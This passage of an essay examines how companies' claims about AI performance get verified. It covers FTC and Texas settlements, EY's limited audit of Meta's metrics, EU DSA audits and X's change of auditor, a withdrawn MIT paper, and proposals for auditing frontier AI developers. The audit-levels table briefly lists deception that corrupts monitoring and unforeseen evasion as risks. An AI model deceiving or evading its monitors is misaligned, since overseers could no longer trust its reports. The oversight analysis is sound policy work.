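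The case ended in a settlement, which the commissioners approved by three votes to none. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The version that the FTC put out for public comment had these main terms:

- Workado may claim that a detection product works only if the claim is not misleading and the company already holds competent and reliable evidence for it.
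- It must keep that evidence, and describe it on its website within a day of making the claim.
- It must email eligible customers about the settlement.
- It must report to the FTC after one year and keep certain records, each for five years.

The order lasts for 20 years, and each later breach can cost Workado up to $53,088. It is mild for a company whose customers have already paid, because it includes no fine or refund for the original claim.

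### What counts as competent and reliable evidence

The Workado order requires evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness" to support the claim. In its advertising cases, the FTC has usually defined scientific evidence as tests or studies that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order doesn't specify a sample size or a kind of comparison. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

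The timeliness requirement matters most for AI products, since a test of last year's model is weak evidence about the one on sale. The order also requires evidence that fits the scope of the claim. Workado's tool may have done well on academic essays, but the company advertised a result for every type of text.

The law is much weaker against figures that are true but incomplete. If a vendor's records show that errors fell from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, the vendor can accurately claim "half the errors" and has the evidence to support it. An agency could still argue that the wording misleads, but only case by case. Drug advertisers in Britain must not give a relative reduction without the absolute one, and that rule is easier to enforce.

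In December 2025 the FTC set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose users could generate fake reviews. The agency has therefore retreated from punishing companies for what customers might do with an AI tool, but its order against Workado over unsupported claims runs until 2045. In late 2026, an American company must still have evidence before it advertises what its AI achieves, but it doesn't have to show that evidence to anyone until an investigator asks.

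### A hallucination rate in Texas hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries and notes for doctors and nurses. It advertised that the software's "severe hallucination rate", or how often it made up something seriously wrong, was less than 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software and that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. The state's attorney general called the rate "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement with the company in September 2024.

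A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 outputs without a severe error to be 95% confident of it. If a clinician needed five minutes to check each output, that would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. Software could do some of the checking, but the result would then depend on how many severe errors the software misses.

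It also matters whether the 100,000 refers to summaries or sentences. If it means summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors. If it means sentences, and a summary has twenty, there could be about 1,080. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that Pieces must now clearly disclose how it defines the metrics in its advertising. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metrics.

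Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its figure. It told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement ends after five years and that the state can rescind it after one. According to Healthcare Dive, the company says the settlement involved no money. The state never published its own rate, so a hospital cannot tell whether the true figure is 1 in 100,000 or a hundred times that. The definition would help the hospital decide what to measure in its own records.

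### What accountants checked at Meta

A company can also pay someone to check its figures before anyone complains. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes quarterly figures on how much content breaks its rules and how much it removes. In August 2020 it promised an independent audit. Sarang (2020) recounts in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* that Meta later chose the accounting firm EY and gave the firm the data and evidence it requested.

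EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) and covers the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures correctly in all material respects and had suitable internal controls. It expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had correctly identified the content that broke its rules.

EY's opinion does not cover whether posts were labelled correctly, which is what outsiders most doubt. Meta estimates how common hate speech is by sampling views of posts and having at least two people judge each post, with a third to settle disagreements. It put the share of Facebook views that showed hate speech at 0.02% to 0.03%. If the reviewers had missed half of it, the true share would have been 0.04% to 0.06%, and EY could have given the same opinion because the arithmetic would still have been correct.

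An audit of the calculation also doesn't stop readers from misunderstanding a figure. Meta reported a "proactive rate" of 95.9% for hate speech on Facebook. This is the share of the content Meta acted on that it had found before a user reported it, but readers could take it to mean that Meta caught nearly all hate speech. Meta acted on 17.4 million pieces, so it found about 16.7 million of them first. If another 17.4 million pieces stayed up unnoticed, those 16.7 million were less than half of the total.

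Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. That figure depends on judging which removals were wrong, a kind of judgement EY's opinion did not cover, and it comes more than three years after the quarter EY examined.

### The European Union's compulsory audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they meet their obligations, including accurate transparency reporting. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analyses the first 19 audit reports, which came out in late 2024.

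To keep auditors independent, the law says that an auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. Platforms must give auditors the data and access to premises they need. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and the rules don't define a material error. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), some audit reports disclose compliance benchmarks that the platforms defined themselves.

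Auditors found that seven of the 19 services either fell short on the basic transparency report or gave too little evidence to judge it. X, Booking.com and the clothing retailer Zalando failed outright on that report. Booking.com met 33 of the 80 obligations that applied to it, and its auditor could not reach a conclusion on another 30. Wikipedia met all 77 of its obligations. These services knew they would be audited, so unaudited reports are probably less accurate.

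Zornetta is more critical of the methods. Most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents, and few compared the transparency reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions, where platforms must record each removal and the reason for it. That comparison needs no special access, and it could reveal whether a company gives the public and the regulator different numbers.

### How X changed its auditor

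EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X hired FTI Consulting, which was the most critical auditor on one of the central duties, assessing and reducing the risks that a platform poses to society. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI found basic gaps in X's risk assessments. X had claimed that one assessment existed but did not give it to FTI.

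X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the European Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. It hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit, and BDO withheld its opinion on those duties. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to do this in many cases where the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

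The pattern is worrying because the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a breach, so auditors give no opinion on the most doubtful claims. FTI did find that X met its duty to give outside researchers real-time access to public data, although the Commission had already accused X of failing to do so. Competent parties can judge the same conduct differently when the standard is vague, so it would be too simple to treat FTI as the honest auditor and BDO as the compliant one.

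The second round of audits covered 23 services. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* cites a count by KPMG, itself one of the auditors, in which the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Some of the improvement is probably real. But the positive, negative and qualified opinions add up to 100% in both years, so the count apparently leaves out withheld opinions. If an auditor withholds an opinion that would have been negative, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform's conduct hasn't changed.

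### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Auditors of the most advanced AI companies would face a harder task, because the products change constantly and much of the evidence is secret. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. The cost estimates below are their own rough guesses.

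| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, with some private documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months; partial view of the models' workings, test logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
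| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a minimum for advanced AI in general and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They want auditors to check companies' claims about misuse, unintended behaviour, security, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots or encouragement of self-harm. These audits would therefore cover OpenAI's figures on responses to people in distress, but not a claim that an office assistant saves 26 minutes a day.

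At the limited level, an auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so its approval would add little evidence for a figure such as "65% fewer" inadequate responses. At the moderate level, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests and look for results the company chose because they were favourable. They could also ask how many measures the company tried and what the failure rate was before the update.

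The proposal for keeping audits current seems especially useful for claims about AI in use. An audit would list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would expire automatically when one of them changed. A company could then no longer quote an audited error rate after replacing the model it was measured on.

### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues treat how to pay auditors as an unsolved problem. Making an auditor's fee independent of the result doesn't help much if the auditor hopes for next year's contract. In the best-known audit failure, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from consulting for it, before a fraud scandal brought Enron down. Even under rules written long after Enron's collapse, X replaced FTI, an auditor that had criticized it.

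Insurers or customers in high-risk industries could pay for audits, or a regulator or independent body could distribute money from an industry-wide levy. Insurers seem the most promising in theory, because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. There is little evidence on any of these schemes, and Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend one. They do want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and a supervisory board that can inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials.

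The proposal has the same independence problem, because several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get some of the auditing work. These contributors have unusually direct experience of how little access companies give, but they also have an interest in greater demand for AI auditors.

### The materials paper

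Access to the original data became the deciding issue for a paper that reported large effects of AI on scientific research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared online in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*, the paper described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

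Economists and journalists cited the paper widely, although it had not been peer reviewed. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT professors whom its author thanked in a footnote, came to doubt it and alerted the university. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, it announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). It asked the website that hosted the paper to mark it as withdrawn, and informed the journal the author had submitted it to. The author had left MIT by then.

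MIT has not published what it found, citing student privacy, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong. Its statement does name the provenance of the data, meaning where they came from. If the data did not come from a company in the way the paper described, the usual safeguards would have performed very unevenly:

| Check | What it can establish | Would it have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
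| A reporting checklist such as CONSORT | The paper describes its methods and results fully | No, because an author can answer every item about data that are not genuine |
| Registration and a pre-analysis plan | The analysis matches what the author planned | No, unless the registry confirmed that the company was taking part |
| Rerunning the author's code | The results follow from the data file | Probably not, because the same file gives the same results |
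| Written confirmation from the company | The company ran the programme and supplied the data | Yes |
| Data sent directly from the company to a journal | The author analysed what the company recorded | Yes |
| Comparison with public patent records | The company filed about as many patents as the paper reports | Probably, if a reviewer knew the company's name |

The checklists don't catch fabricated studies because they improve how a study is described and assume that it took place. A fabricated trial could even score higher than an honest one, since its author never has to explain missing data or a site that dropped out. Rerunning the code caught many errors in published economics, but it has a similar limit because it starts from whatever data file the author provides. A careful statistician might still notice patterns that real data rarely have.

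Confirming the source would have taken little effort. A journal or university could ask for a signed agreement with the company before anyone relied on the results, and could keep the company's name private if necessary. An agreement would not show whether the company gave its researchers false records, so detecting that would require an audit of the records.

MIT issued its statement about six months after the paper was published, and only because two well-placed readers had doubts and the university had the power to question the author. A vendor's case study usually has no such readers and no institution that can question the vendor. A customer who reads that an AI tool raised patents by 39% at an unnamed company can check the figure no better than readers of the MIT paper could.

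### Sharing data without publishing it

Companies often cannot release raw data, because the records include patients, customers or trade secrets. Some alternatives are well established. For example, firms negotiating a merger let a small team examine confidential records in a sealed computer system, under rules that keep the information from anyone who could exploit it. Brundage and colleagues propose similar access for auditors of AI companies. Auditors could work on the company's premises, or use software that runs their tests without showing either side the other's secrets, though developers have so far tried such software only on small systems.

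In July 2025 the European Commission adopted rules that let approved researchers apply for non-public data from the largest online platforms. This could allow some of the checks that EY did not make at Meta. Researchers with a random sample of posts could judge which ones broke the platform's rules and compare the result with the platform's own figure. The right applies only to platforms and search engines above a certain size, so it does not cover a company that sells an AI scheduling tool to hospitals.

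### What the new AI laws make companies report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on disasters, and neither requires an independent audit. Under SB 53, signed in September 2025, large developers of advanced AI must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

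The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model that powers chatbots, goes further on independent evaluation. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign it must undergo such evaluation, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many leading developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Signatories send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

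None of the three requires a developer to publish how often its product helps or harms people in ordinary use. California requires a company to report a near-disaster, but not to publish the share of conversations in which its chatbot responded badly to a suicidal user. If the company announces that this share has fallen by 65%, it doesn't have to disclose the share before or after the fall, or let anyone check those figures. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but claims about errors avoided or hours saved are covered by ordinary advertising law, as were the claims about the detector and the hospital software.

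### The case against compulsory audits

The most obvious objection to compulsory audits is their cost. Even the limited level of audit could cost $300,000 or more. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but it could exceed the annual sales of a small firm with one product. The EU avoids this problem by exempting smaller platforms, so nobody verifies the reports of services just below the threshold. Requiring an audit for every AI product would probably favour the largest sellers.

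There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of advanced AI. If a law suddenly required every company to be audited, companies would have to turn to general accounting firms, which can check whether a procedure exists but may not be able to judge whether a model is safe. In the first DSA audits, many auditors similarly checked only whether a platform had documented its risk assessment.

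A weak audit can do more harm than none if people rely on it. Investors have long expected audits to guarantee there is no fraud, but accountants promise only "reasonable assurance" that there are no material errors. Audits have a poor record of catching deliberate deception. A hospital that sees "independently audited" beside an AI tool's error rate may skip its own trial, even if the auditor checked only the arithmetic, as EY did for Meta.

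Opponents can also argue that it is too early to settle the standards. There is no agreed definition of a material change in an AI system, so a law written now might force companies to document the wrong things for years. Deeper access also creates security risks, since each additional person who can examine a model's inner workings could leak it.

These objections apply much more strongly to a general duty to audit whole companies than to a duty to let someone check a particular published figure. Suppose a chatbot company reports that 10% of its responses to people in distress were inadequate. Two clinicians could each independently judge the same 2,000 randomly chosen responses. At ten minutes per response, this would take about 670 hours in total. The check would cost about $100,000 at $150 an hour and have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. The clinicians would need the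 text of the conversations, under the same confidentiality rules as the company's own reviewers, but not access to the model.

A company can escape a duty that applies only to published figures by publishing nothing. The DSA deals with this by requiring platforms to publish certain figures every year, whether or not they are flattering, and then requiring an audit.
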